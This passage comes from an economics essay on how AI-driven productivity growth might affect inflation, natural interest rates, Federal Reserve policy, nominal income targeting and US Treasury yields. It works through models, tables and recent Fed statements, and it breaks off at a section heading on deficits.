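Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im (2026), in *From AI productivity to disinflation*, use a version of this formula that also includes other costs, such as energy. They argue that inflation won't necessarily fall because AI raises productivity. They point out that a coffee shop with a dozen rivals on the same street can't keep a cost saving for long, but the only pharmacy in a small town can. A software company may pass on its gain as extra features instead of a lower subscription price.

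But wider margins can't absorb a large productivity gain for long. Thiagarajan and his co-authors cite an estimate that the average American firm's price rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% above it in 2016. Even that very large increase raised prices relative to costs by only about 0.8% a year. If margins widened at that pace again, they would offset less than half of a 2-point rise in productivity growth, and the rest would have to go into higher wages or lower inflation.

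### Why slow-improving services matter more over time

Productivity growth in the formula is a weighted average over all industries, and the weights of the fastest-improving ones often shrink. The economist William Baumol explained why in 1967. Barbers are hardly more productive than they were a century ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will find other work. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying both, a growing share of their spending goes to haircuts.

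To see how strong this effect can be, suppose households spend half their money on goods that AI helps to make and half on services that never improve. Productivity in the AI industries grows by 10% a year, wages are the same everywhere, and people always buy goods and services in the same proportions.

| Year | Share of spending on AI-made goods | Productivity growth in the whole economy | Inflation if wages grow by 4% |
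|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.8% | −0.7% |
| 10 | 28% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 13% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 30 | 5% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

After 30 years, the AI industries are improving as fast as ever, but their products have become so cheap that they barely affect average prices. Average prices therefore fall at first and then rise almost as fast as wages. The growth that would push up real interest rates also fades, so Baumol's effect weakens both the fall in inflation and the rise in real rates.

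The result depends on people wanting goods and services together. If they readily switch to whatever gets cheaper, spending moves towards the fast-improving industries and growth speeds up (Musalem, 2026, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy*). AI might also weaken the effect by doing work in law, teaching and medicine, where productivity has usually grown slowly.

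### What the central bank decides

A central bank can't change the price of a contract relative to a haircut, but it strongly influences how fast total spending grows in dollars. If cheaper production pulls inflation below 2%, the bank can cut its interest rate to encourage borrowing and spending. Firms then compete harder for workers, wages rise faster, and inflation returns to 2%. If productivity grows by 4% a year and margins are steady, wages have to grow by 6% a year to keep inflation at 2%.

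The bank can't keep its rate low indefinitely, though. Once inflation is back at 2%, it has to set its rate at about the natural rate plus 2%, and faster growth has probably raised the natural rate. Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, explains that the effect on rates depends on how long the productivity gain lasts. If productivity jumps and then slips back, people expect to be less well off later, so they save more and the natural rate falls. If productivity keeps growing faster, the natural rate rises, and the bank usually has to raise its own rate to prevent higher inflation.

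According to Thiagarajan and colleagues, Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, argues that AI is structurally disinflationary and could allow lower policy rates. That could be true for a few years, if costs fell faster than spending grew. But a few years of low inflation have little effect on long-term yields. If investors expected inflation of 1% for three years and 2% for the next seven, the average over ten years would be 1.7%. That would lower the ten-year yield by 0.3 points, while a real rate 1 point higher throughout the ten years would raise it by a full point.

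If investors fully trust the 2% target, expected long-run inflation doesn't move, and the whole rise in the real rate passes into nominal yields. Kim and Ulate measure this trust by how strongly long-run inflation expectations in markets respond to monetary policy. In the United States, it varied between 1999 and 2026, according to a summary in the San Francisco Fed's *Research and Publications*. Breakeven inflation of 2.16% in December suggests that investors still expect inflation to stay close to the target.

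### When falling inflation cancels the rise in real rates

A central bank could instead aim for steady growth in the total number of dollars spent on the economy's output each year, a policy called nominal GDP targeting or nominal income targeting. It would then let inflation fall whenever output grew faster.

Suppose the population is constant, consumption grows as fast as output, and the bank keeps money spending growing at a fixed rate n. Spending grows because people buy more and because prices rise, so whatever part of n doesn't come from real growth, g, must be inflation:

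inflation = n − g

By the Ramsey rule, the real rate is ρ + θg. Leaving out the term premium, the nominal rate is the sum of the two:

nominal rate = ρ + θg + n − g = ρ + n + (θ − 1)g

If θ is 1, the last term disappears. Faster growth raises the real rate and lowers inflation by the same amount, so the nominal rate doesn't change. If θ is below 1, inflation falls by more than the real rate rises, and the nominal rate falls. If θ is above 1, the nominal rate rises.

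To see why the dividing line is at 1, suppose a household's consumption doubles while prices halve. If θ = 1, the household values each extra item half as much as before, but a dollar buys twice as many, so an extra dollar is worth the same to it. It therefore has no reason to ask for a different return on a bond that pays in dollars. If θ = 2, it values each extra item only a quarter as much. A dollar still buys twice as many items, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to the household, which will want a higher return before it lends.

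The table shows how interest rates change when growth rises from 2% to 4% and ρ is 1%. I set nominal spending growth at 4%, so inflation starts at 2% under both policies.

| θ | Real rate | Nominal rate with a 2% inflation target | Nominal rate with 4% growth in money spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% → 3% | 4% → 5% | 4% → 3% |
| 1 | 3% → 5% | 5% → 7% | 5% → 5% |
| 2 | 5% → 9% | 7% → 11% | 7% → 9% |

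Real yields rise in every row, whichever policy the bank follows, even where the nominal rate falls from 4% to 3%.

A 4% rate has a precedent in the United States, where money spending appeared to grow steadily at that rate from the end of the Great Recession until 2020, according to the economist David Beckworth in the Hoover Institution's *Monetary Policy and Central Bank Targets*. Part of that growth came from a rising population. When the population grows, n in the formula has to be the growth of money spending per person.

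The cross-country evidence suggests that an extra point of growth raises real rates by about half a point. If so, nominal yields would rise by half a point under an inflation target and fall by half a point under nominal income targeting. Halperin favours a higher θ. In the Mercatus Center interview, his best estimate of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 0.7, which implies a θ of about 1.4. Nominal yields would then rise by 0.4 points under nominal income targeting. Yields could therefore move in either direction under nominal income targeting, but under a credible inflation target they rise whenever real rates do.

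This comparison doesn't depend on the Ramsey rule. With money spending on a fixed path, each extra point of growth lowers inflation by a point, so nominal yields fall whenever the real rate rises by less than a point. That could happen even if θ were 1, because people fear losing their jobs or because the gains go mostly to savers. A central bank could also choose a policy between the two in the table. If it let inflation fall by half a point for each extra point of growth, nominal yields would stay the same at θ = 0.5 and rise by half a point at θ = 1.

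### The case for letting prices fall

The Federal Reserve has a 2% inflation target, but some economists think prices should fall when productivity rises. In *Less Than Zero*, Selgin (1997) proposes a "productivity norm", under which prices would fall as production became more efficient and rise when a war or a bad harvest made goods scarce. To achieve this, the central bank would let money spending grow only as fast as the supply of labour, or of labour and capital together. Selgin expects prices would then fall 1% to 3% a year in normal times. Under this norm, American consumer prices would have roughly halved between 1948 and 1976, but they nearly tripled.

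Selgin argues that falling prices do no harm when they come from lower costs. In a slump, firms have to cut prices because customers spend less, while their wage bills stay the same. A firm that becomes more efficient can charge less and still make the same profit, and it often invested in the new technology for that purpose. To keep the average price steady as costs fall, the central bank must create extra money. Selgin thinks this money reaches the bond market first and holds real interest rates below their natural level for a time, which encourages bad investments.

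He also illustrates the policy's effect on interest rates with an economy whose only capital is machines that never wear out. Each machine earns £500 a year and sells for £10,000, so machines and bonds both return 5%. Then better designs raise the machines' output by 4% every year. If prices fall by 4% a year, each machine still earns £500 and bonds still pay 5%, although their real return is now 9.2%. If the bank holds prices steady, the machines' earnings grow by 4% a year and bonds have to pay 9.2%.

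This is the result for θ = 1, and Selgin gets it by assuming that the machines still sell for £10,000. People who expect to be much richer may not pay that much for future income. With θ = 2, they would want a 9% nominal return and would pay only about £5,600 for a machine. Nominal rates would then rise even though prices were falling.

Caratelli and Halperin (2025), in *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Menu Costs*, develop another of Selgin's arguments, about the cost of changing prices. A restaurant has to print new menus, a supermarket has to pay staff to replace labels, and a small business owner has to spend time working out what to charge. Studies they cite estimate these costs at 0.6% to 1.2% of firms' revenue.

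In the Mercatus interview, Halperin explains the argument with a town of 100 firms, one of which becomes more productive. Its costs halve, so its price should halve relative to everyone else's. If the central bank lets the price level fall, that firm halves its price and the other 99 do nothing. The average price drops by about 0.7%. To keep the average steady, the bank has to stimulate spending until the other 99 firms each raise their prices by 0.7%, while the productive firm cuts its own by slightly less than half. Relative prices end up the same in both cases, but in the second, all 100 firms have paid to change their prices instead of just one.

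In the standard models that support inflation targeting, firms can change their prices only at random times, so some are stuck with the wrong price. Because large errors do disproportionate harm, small errors in every industry are better than large ones in a single industry, and a stable price level spreads the errors out. Caratelli and Halperin instead let firms change their prices whenever they are willing to pay the cost of doing so, which means the central bank should keep the number of changes low. In their main model, it does this by keeping money wages steady and letting prices fall when productivity rises.

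Caratelli and Halperin also built a larger model with six industries and fitted it to American data. In that model, switching from an inflation target to a target for money wages was worth as much to households as a permanent 0.32% rise in consumption, or $160 a year for a household that spends $50,000. This modest gain comes from the ordinary ups and downs of productivity in different industries. They did not study a permanent rise in growth.

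Their argument also gets weaker as AI's effects become more general. If productivity rose by the same percentage in every industry, no relative price would have to change. Firms could leave all their prices alone while wages rose, so a stable price level would be best. If the one industry that improves is larger than all the others combined, it costs less for the others to raise their prices than for that industry to cut its own, so the best policy lets the price level rise. The case for falling prices is therefore strongest when AI transforms a few industries, which would lower the price level only slightly. AI might also make prices cheaper to change. Halperin mentions electronic shelf labels and AI agents that shop for people.

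Halperin calls nominal income targeting "eclectically optimal" because models in which wages adjust slowly, debts are fixed in money terms, or people are poorly informed also favour something close to it. He admits that nobody has compared these problems directly to see which matters most. In March 2026 he hoped to release a paper called "Optimal Monetary Policy for the Singularity" that summer, but it does not seem to have appeared. He did say the central bank would have to follow the natural rate upwards.

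### Debts, wages and the floor on interest rates

Falling prices make it harder to repay a fixed debt if the borrower's income falls too. But under nominal income targeting, average income in dollars keeps growing at the same rate. Suppose an average household's mortgage payments take 25% of its income, and real growth turns out to be 4% a year when everyone had expected 2%. Under a 4% nominal income target, the household's income grows by 4% a year, and after ten years the payments take 17% of it, as the household had planned. Under a 2% inflation target, its income grows by 6% a year, and the payments take only 14%.

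When cheaper production lowers inflation, the average borrower is no worse off than planned, but misses the gain they would have made at the lender's expense if inflation had not fallen. Selgin considers this fair, because lenders would have asked for a higher rate if they had known growth would speed up. But Keynes saw a social advantage in letting the burden of debt shrink.

A policy of letting prices fall would be hardest on indebted workers who gain nothing from AI. Suppose AI leaves a translator's real pay unchanged for ten years while everyone else gets richer. With 2% inflation, her pay in dollars rises by 22%, and her mortgage payments fall from 25% of her income to about 21%. With no inflation, they stay at 25%.

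Another objection is that employers rarely cut wages in dollars, even when demand for their workers has fallen. Inflation lets them reduce real pay without doing so. If money spending grows by 4% a year and labour's share of income is stable, average pay rises by 4%, so few employers would need to cut wages. But if AI reduced labour's share from 60% to 40% over ten years, the total wage bill would be about 1% lower in dollars at the end of the decade, and many workers would face cuts. Under a 2% inflation target with 4% growth, the wage bill would instead rise by 19%. In Rachel's scenario, labour's share falls by only 1.1 points, which would make little difference.

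Under Selgin's stricter rule, average money wages would hardly grow even in normal times, so cuts would be more common. He replies that if demand for an industry's workers has fallen permanently, layoffs can move them to growing industries just as wage cuts would, though some of them would spend months looking for work.

The policy could be impossible to carry out if it required a nominal interest rate far below zero, because savers would hold cash, which pays no interest, instead. With θ = 1, this problem does not arise, because the nominal rate in the table stays at 5% however fast the economy grows. With θ = 0.5, the rate falls by half a percentage point for every extra point of growth and reaches zero when growth is about 10%. Well before growth reached that level, the central bank would have less room to cut rates in a recession.

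The floor on interest rates becomes a problem sooner if AI holds down the safe real rate. According to elsiejang1's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, Beckworth has considered a future in which AI raises real growth to 6% a year. If nominal spending grew by 4%, prices would fall by about 2% a year and cash would earn a real return of 2%. The central bank could keep spending on its path only if the natural rate were at least that high. In Maresca's second model, growth reaches 11% while the safe real rate is close to zero. With the same growth in spending, prices would fall by about 6% a year, and safe bonds would have to pay a nominal rate of about −6%. Savers would refuse to hold them, so the real rate would stay far too high and the economy would slump.

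A central bank could avoid both the wage cuts and the floor by letting nominal spending grow faster, say by 8% a year. But if the AI boom then didn't happen and growth stayed at 2%, inflation would be 6%.

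## When the spending comes before the extra output

AI can raise inflation for several years before lowering it, because firms and households start spending their expected gains before AI has made the economy much more productive. Technology companies are already spending heavily on data centers. In August, the two leading AI labs were selling AI services at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, according to *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), the Fed chair's Jackson Hole speech. Builders need copper, electricity and electricians now, but most of the extra output will come later, if at all.

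A few years of higher inflation would have little effect on long-term yields if investors were sure it would pass. The effect would be much larger if the Fed's response made them doubt its 2% target.

### How the timing of the gains affects inflation

Musalem uses the textbook sticky-price model, in which firms change their prices only now and then, to explain the problem. When customers want more than firms can comfortably produce, firms compete for workers, wages rise, and each firm charges more the next time it sets its prices. Prices rise more slowly when customers want less. At the natural rate, customers want exactly as much as the economy can produce.

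Suppose the economy can produce 100 units a year and people consume all of them. With no growth, ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the natural rate is 1%. At that rate, people want to consume as much this year as they expect to consume next year.

Now suppose a temporary jump in productivity lets the economy produce 102 units this year but only 100 next year. At a real rate of 1%, people still want only 100 units this year, because that is all they will have next year. Firms have spare capacity, and inflation falls. The real rate would have to fall to about −1% for firms to sell all 102 units, so the central bank should cut rates.

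The result is the opposite if the economy can produce 102 units this year and 2% more every year after that. People expect to consume 104 units next year, so at a real rate of 1% they want 104 now, which is more than firms can make. The natural rate has risen to 3%, and inflation rises unless the central bank raises its rate too. Musalem points out that if people expect faster productivity growth to last, the extra demand for workers can raise firms' costs by more than the productivity growth cuts them.

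News of future gains, which economists call a news shock, raises demand while capacity stays the same. Suppose that of the 100 units the economy produces, people consume 80 and firms invest 20. Firms then learn that AI will be very profitable and want to invest 22 units this year, in data centers that will take several years to pay off. That leaves 78 units to consume. If consumption returns to 80 next year, it will have grown by 2.6%, so this year's natural rate rises from 1% to 3.6%. The true rise would be smaller, because firms would invest less at a higher rate. If the central bank leaves the real rate at 1%, households still want 80 units and firms want 22, but the economy can produce only 100.

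News of future growth could raise inflation early even if it called for no investment. Suppose everyone learns that output will jump by 10% in five years' time. Consumption can't grow before then, so the natural short rate stays at 1% for four years and rises to about 11% in the fifth. The five-year real yield should rise to about 3% at once, which is enough to stop people from spending the gain in advance. But if people expect the central bank to keep its real rate at 1% even in the fifth year, the five-year yield won't rise, and they will try to consume 10% more straight away. For more on news shocks, Musalem refers to Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, who studied them in the St. Louis Fed's own model of the economy.

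The three cases compare as follows:

| | Inflation if the real interest rate doesn't change | Natural rate | Best response of the central bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary gain in productivity | Falls | Falls | Cut its rate |
| Lasting rise in productivity growth | Can rise | Rises | Raise its rate |
| News of future gains | Rises now, may fall once the gains arrive | Rises now | Raise its rate now, cut later if inflation eases |

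If growth stays fast after the gains arrive, the natural rate stays high too. The later cut would undo only the part of the increase that held back the early rush of spending.

AI might also raise the level of productivity once without changing its later growth. If the economy could produce 102 units this year and every year after, people would want to buy 102 at the old interest rate, and neither inflation nor the natural rate would move. But people may take years to realise how much richer they have become. Until they do, they spend less than the economy can produce, and inflation falls. In the model, then, AI can hold prices down for a long period, but only if people underestimate it. Share prices and data center budgets suggest that investors, at least, have not underestimated it.

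### What AI is doing to prices now

AI's effect on prices is easiest to see in memory chips. AI servers need high-bandwidth memory, which chipmakers produce from silicon wafers that they would otherwise use to make memory for laptops and phones. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, reports that prices of personal computers and related equipment rose 9.7% in a year. In October, smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. Several Fed policymakers also worry about how much copper, electricity and electronic equipment AI data centers need.

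Electricity supply is particularly slow to expand. In *Kevin Warsh Wants to Know If AI Can Transform the Economy*, Duprey (2026) cites Energy Department projections that data centers could use up to 12% of American electricity by 2028. Data centers have also made other kinds of building more expensive, as Minneapolis Fed economists observed.

Even so, these products are a small part of household spending. Suppose computers, phones and similar goods make up 1% of spending, and their prices rise by 10% instead of staying the same. That adds 0.1 percentage points to inflation. If electricity makes up 2.5% of spending and its price rises by 6% instead of 2%, that adds another 0.1 points. But when Warsh spoke in August, inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, or 1.7 points above the target, as measured by the Fed's preferred price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). Over the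 previous six months, the annual rate was 4.1%.

Inflation is also too widespread for chips and electricity to explain it. Warsh looked at the 199 components of the index and found that 54% of goods and services had risen in price by more than 3% in a year, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. Oil is part of the reason. *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move* (Almazora, 2026) reports that it cost more than $100 a barrel in October. Tariffs also raised the prices of many goods in 2025.

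AI probably adds more to inflation through total spending than through the prices of particular products. Data centers employ builders and engineers who then spend their wages, and Musalem notes that rising AI share prices have encouraged shareholders to spend more. If share prices add $5 trillion to household wealth and people spend 3 cents of each extra dollar, demand rises by $150 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP. Falling share prices can reduce spending in the same way, and an index of AI companies that Levin follows fell by as much as 10% in October.

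In February, former Fed economist Jonathan Wright thought AI would neither lower inflation nor raise it much in the near term (GlobeSt, 2026). Inflation has since risen from about 3% to 3.7%, but oil could account for much of that increase.

The shortage of memory chips should be temporary. Chipmakers are building new factories that will open in 2027 and 2028, and Levin expects prices to cool sooner if AI companies slow their spending. Even without new factories, memory prices add to inflation only while they are rising. The Fed can ignore such an increase as long as it doesn't spread to wages and other prices.

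### Whether productivity is growing faster yet

Faster productivity growth would relieve this pressure, but it is hard to tell whether it has begun. Output per hour at American businesses grew by 2.2% a year between the start of 2020 and the third quarter of 2025, up from 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle, according to *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics* (Jefferson, 2026). Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, thinks AI may have had some early effect, but he also credits new businesses and the labor-saving equipment firms bought when workers were scarce during the pandemic.

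Musalem reports that productivity growth slowed to an annual rate of 1.6% in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. It has since picked up, and output per hour in the second quarter was about 2% higher than a year earlier.

Economists at the St. Louis Fed used a statistical model to judge whether the productivity trend has changed. The model assumes that the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow productivity growth, and estimates from the data which kind of period the economy is in. They estimated a 25% chance that it was in a period of fast growth in the first quarter of 2026. Musalem considers that probability too low to base interest rates on.

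It is too soon to answer confidently with any model. If productivity growth in any one year typically differs from its trend by 1.25 percentage points, it would take about six years of data to tell a 3% trend from a 2% trend with the usual statistical confidence. According to remarks published by the Philadelphia Fed (2026), telling different paths for long-run productivity apart will take years rather than months.

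The 25% estimate is also a poor guide to what AI will do later. When firms adopt a new technology, they spend time and money on training, software and reorganisation before they get much out of it, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. A low estimate now doesn't rule out a boom in a few years.

Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, cites an estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. But Barr cautions that the benefits of earlier inventions are fading, so the economy may need AI just to keep growing at its usual pace. In that case, AI would make people richer than they would have been without it, but growth would not rise above its past average. The natural rate would then stay about where it is instead of falling.

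### The argument inside the Federal Reserve

When Warsh became Fed chair in May 2026, many people expected him to use AI as a reason to cut interest rates. In a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, which Levin quotes, he called AI "a significant disinflationary force". He reasoned that if AI lets firms produce more at lower cost, the economy can grow quickly without higher inflation, and the Fed has less need to slow it. At his confirmation hearing in April, Warsh suggested that AI could greatly increase supply but affect demand less, according to an economist quoted in InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals ‘American Ingenuity’*.

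Two of his colleagues had already reached a different conclusion. In February, Barr said the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". He agreed that higher productivity would let wages and output grow faster without adding to inflation. But he expected firms to need more capital and households to save less, both of which raise the natural rate. He also warned that AI could be inflationary in the short term if data centers needed more power than the grid could deliver.

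Jefferson had made a similar case eleven days earlier. He thought a lasting rise in productivity growth would probably raise the natural rate "at least temporarily", and that demand from AI investment could raise inflation before the extra output arrived. But he too hoped that strong productivity growth would help bring inflation down.

All three men therefore think AI will eventually lower costs. Barr and Jefferson differ from Warsh's earlier position on how much AI adds to demand, and so on what interest rate will keep inflation at 2% afterwards. Suppose cheaper production brings inflation down from 3.7% to 2% while the natural rate rises from 1.5% to 2.5%. The policy rate that keeps inflation at 2% would then be 4.5%, compared with 3.5% at the old natural rate. Inflation would have fallen, as Warsh predicted, but the Fed would have no room to cut from today's level.

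As chair, Warsh has become more cautious. At Jackson Hole in August, he asked whether AI would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity and, "if so, when?" He also asked whether the next generation of AI would need even more capital or help find ways to use less. If AI needed little new capital, one of Barr's two reasons to expect a higher natural rate would no longer hold.

In September, the Fed's rate-setting committee voted unanimously to raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to its present level. It was the first increase in three years. Warsh defended the decision in Bangkok on October 16, where he said that AI was affecting demand before supply (Almazora). He also named AI investment as one cause of higher inflation (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Fed chair Warsh says price stability is key*).

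By then, Warsh described the effects AI was having on the economy much as Jefferson did. He still expected large benefits in the medium term, though he thought the path would be "very bumpy".

On October 28, the Fed left its rate unchanged. The *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (Warsh, 2026) describes productivity growth as strong and inflation as too high. Warsh says the Fed's job is to stop price rises in some industries from spreading through the economy.

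Warsh discussed AI again at a San Francisco conference on November 16. He argued that it could speed up the invention of new ideas, and that growth could then stay well above its long-run average. In the model above, the natural rate rises most in this case. But he didn't comment on what the Fed should do next, and he didn't mention inflation, although Rugaber notes that many of Warsh's colleagues blame data centers for faster price increases.

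Warsh spent more time on the risks than he had in earlier speeches. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Fed staff have begun to work through several possible futures. In one, everyone shares in the gains, and growth stays high with nearly full employment. In another, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall and the economy slows. That would also lower inflation and interest rates, but the cause would be a collapse in demand rather than cheaper production.

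On November 13, before the conference, Jefferson said that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates over time, even if inflation fell. On November 19, after the conference, he said that the AI boom was raising inflation now and that any relief from productivity would come "in the future", without suggesting a date. Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, reports that the Fed is expected to raise its rate by another quarter point on December 9.

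### Should the Fed wait for the gains?

The Fed could accept higher inflation now in the hope that AI will lower it later. Musalem argues against this because keeping its rate too low would do more harm than keeping it too high. If the Fed keeps its rate high and the productivity gains from AI arrive, it can cut. If it keeps its rate low and the gains don't arrive, inflation stays high, and people may stop believing that it will return to 2%. The Fed kept its rate too low in the 1970s, when it overestimated productivity growth and let inflation take hold. It needed very high interest rates and a severe recession to regain control.

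Musalem says less about the harm from keeping rates high. If the gains are already arriving, some people will be needlessly out of work, and home builders in particular will build less than they could have. The harm is small now, because unemployment was only 4.1% in August and inflation is far from the target. It would be larger if inflation were close to 2% and unemployment were rising.

Some argue that low rates would bring the gains forward. Cheaper borrowing should encourage research and purchases of new equipment, and the resulting productivity growth would later reduce inflation. Musalem replies that this takes a lot of faith, both in the technology and in the Fed's power to influence investment in it. The figures in Wachter and Wachter support his doubt about the Fed's influence, because AI equipment wears out so fast that its buyers respond little to interest rates. A rate cut would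 do more to encourage other investment, such as factories and offices, and the extra demand for builders and materials would add to inflation.

Companies that borrow heavily to build data centers are more sensitive to interest rates. Levin reports that yields on the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, surged in October. But a company may also have to pay more to borrow because lenders doubt that it will earn enough, and a lower policy rate would do little to reduce that doubt.

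### How an early cut could raise long-term yields

The Fed's rate directly affects only the first part of a ten-year bond's life. Suppose the Fed cuts its rate by 1 percentage point and investors expect the cut to be reversed after two years. The average short rate expected over the ten years falls by 0.2 points, and the ten-year yield should fall by about as much.

Now suppose the cut also convinces investors that the Fed will tolerate inflation half a point higher than before. They still expect the short rate to be 1 point lower for two years, but they expect it to be half a point higher for the other eight, because the Fed can't hold the real rate below its natural level indefinitely. The average expected short rate over the ten years rises by 0.2 points. A quarter-point rise in expected inflation over those eight years would cancel the effect of the cut. Investors would also be less certain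 what the Fed would do next, so they would probably want a larger inflation risk premium, which would raise the yield further.

Musalem warns that a rate cut intended to help investment could make long-term borrowing more expensive. This is most likely when inflation has been above target for a long time, as it has been for nearly six years.

The same thing can happen without a cut if the Fed fails to notice that the natural rate has risen. Suppose the Fed thinks the natural rate is 1%, so it sets its policy rate at 3% when inflation is 2% and raises it by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation. AI then lifts the true natural rate to 2%. If the Fed recognised this, it would raise the policy rate to 4%, and inflation would stay at 2%. If it doesn't, the policy rate is too low, and inflation rises until the rule brings the real rate up to 2%, which happens when inflation is 4% and the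 policy rate is 6%. Once investors expected this to last, long-term nominal yields would be about 2 points higher than if the Fed had raised its rate promptly, even though the real rate would be the same.

It is unclear how close the Fed is to this mistake. Subtracting the past year's inflation of 3.7% from the Fed's rate of about 3.9% gives a real rate of about 0.2%, well below the New York Fed model's estimate of 1.65% for the natural rate. But borrowers and lenders care about future inflation. If they expect about 2.3%, the real rate is 1.6%, almost equal to the estimate. So the present rate is high enough only if people keep expecting inflation to fall.

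Investors do seem to believe that inflation will stay contained. Musalem saw long-term inflation expectations drifting up in May, but Warsh described them as stable in August, and December's breakeven inflation supports his view. Duprey reports that the ten-year yield rose from 4.86% to 5.15% in the week to November 13, and thinks this shows investors doubt that faster growth will come without inflation. Some may have, since the government reported that week that inflation had accelerated in October. But the ten-year TIPS yield has risen by almost 0.9 percentage points since May, which fear of inflation alone would not explain.

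If investors did lose confidence, short-term yields would probably fall after a rate cut while long-term yields and breakeven inflation rose. A fall in short-term yields alone is no cause for alarm. Levin reports, for example, that the two-year yield fell by as much as 0.11 percentage points during the day on October 28 because traders thought Warsh sounded less eager to raise rates. They still put the chance of a rate increase in December at about 83%.

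## How growth changes government debt and the term premium

The US government takes a share of most of what Americans earn, so an AI boom would improve its finances even if Congress did nothing. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that the government will collect 17.5% of GDP this year and spend 23.3%. Faster growth would narrow the gap, because tax revenue rises with income while much of the spending depends on how many people are old or ill. The Treasury would sell fewer bonds, and investors would have less reason to fear that a future government will let inflation erode its debts. Both changes could lower nominal yields even as the expected real short rate rises.

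### What a tenth of a point is worth

Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), make the boldest case for this effect. They start from CBO's rules of thumb, which show how changes in the economy would alter its budget projections. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion. Mandatory spending, which covers programs such as Social Security and Medicare, falls by only $43 billion. CBO considers the effects roughly symmetrical, so an equal increase in productivity growth would improve the budget by about as much as the slowdown would worsen it.

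Tax brackets rise with inflation but not with real incomes, so people who become richer pay a larger share of their income in tax. Few benefits rise with real incomes in the same way. A Social Security pension is initially based on past wages, but after that it rises only with prices. Kung and his co-authors therefore estimate that 1% more GDP raises Social Security spending by only 0.25% after ten years, and by 0.81% after thirty, when most of today's pensioners have died.

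Subtracting $43 billion from $572 billion gives $529 billion, but the deficit widens by only $388 billion. The difference is probably interest, because slower growth lowers interest rates and therefore the government's interest payments. In a boom, higher rates would offset about a quarter of the gain. The effect may have shrunk a little since CBO made these estimates. In the 2026 edition of its rules, none of the four scenarios adds more than $379 billion to deficits.

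Kung and his co-authors say that an extra 1% of GDP raises revenue by 1.07% in one place and by 1.53% in another. CBO's numbers fit the higher figure better. If revenue only kept pace with GDP, 0.1 points of extra growth would bring in about $410 billion over ten years, so CBO's $572 billion implies that revenue rises by about 1.4% for each extra 1% of GDP. *The silent wager* (Bales, 2026), a report for the German development bank KfW, also takes 1.53% from the full paper.

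### From a better budget to lower yields

To get from the budget to bond prices, Kung and his co-authors treat the national debt as a claim on future primary surpluses, meaning revenue minus all spending except interest. They project these surpluses from CBO's 30-year baseline and discount them at Treasury yields plus 2.6 percentage points, because tax revenue is risky. They also let real interest rates rise about one-for-one with growth. In trillions of dollars, the results are:

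| | CBO baseline | 0.1 points more growth |
|---|---|---|
| Value of surpluses over the next 30 years | −12.5 | −11.2 |
| Value of surpluses after that | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| Value of the debt | 32.1 | 33.4 |

The debt gains $1.3 trillion in value. It would gain $2.5 trillion if real rates stayed fixed, so higher real rates cancel about half of that gain.

Kung and his co-authors say that yields would fall by about 70 basis points if Treasury prices rose by 4%, but they give 101 in their notes. The first figure is right if a one-percentage-point fall in yields raises the average bond's price by about 6%, and the second is right if it raises the price by 4%. They split the larger figure into 39 basis points from lower expected inflation, 44 from a lower term premium and 17 from a higher convenience yield, which is the return investors give up because Treasuries are safe and easy to sell.

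Either figure is very large for a tenth of a point of growth, and larger changes give impossible results. Half a point of extra growth adds $6.5 trillion, or 20%, to the value of the debt, which would require the ten-year yield to fall by about 3 points, from 5% to 2%. The authors also assume that the real short rate would rise by half a point, to about 1.9%. That would leave almost nothing for expected inflation and the term premium, which now make up 3.6 points of the yield. A point of extra growth raises the value of the debt by 108%, and yields would have to fall to about −7%.

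The calculation fails because bondholders can't collect more than the government has promised them. Once they are confident of repayment in money that holds its value, any further revenue benefits taxpayers. The same limit casts doubt on the claim by Kung and his co-authors that bondholders gain from uncertainty about growth. In their model, bondholders lose 87% of the debt's value if growth is a percentage point lower, and gain more than that if it is a point higher. But uncertainty hurts bondholders if their gains are capped and their losses are not.

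Even a small gain might not reach bondholders. The government is expected to run deficits for the next 30 years, so the debt is worth $32 trillion only because investors expect Congress to correct the budget eventually. Kung and his co-authors assume that this correction will be the same share of GDP with or without AI. If Congress responded to a smaller debt by raising taxes less, future surpluses would be worth no more than before and yields wouldn't need to fall.

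*America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) describes two views of public debt. In the models central banks use, future taxes pay for whatever the government borrows, so news about deficits shouldn't move yields. That was nearly true in the 2010s. Since 2020, yields have risen on days with bad news about deficits, through higher inflation expectations, a higher term premium and a lower convenience yield. If investors now take the other view, that Treasuries are risky, good news about revenue should lower yields through the same three channels.

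Surveys suggest that investors may respond less than this. *Beliefs about Government Debt Valuation and Sustainability* (Delao and Li, 2026) reports an experiment in which bond investors saw CBO's debt projections. Seeing them raised the investors' estimate of the chance of a debt crisis within ten years by 13 percentage points, but had no significant effect on how many Treasuries they planned to hold.

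### What deficits have done to interest rates

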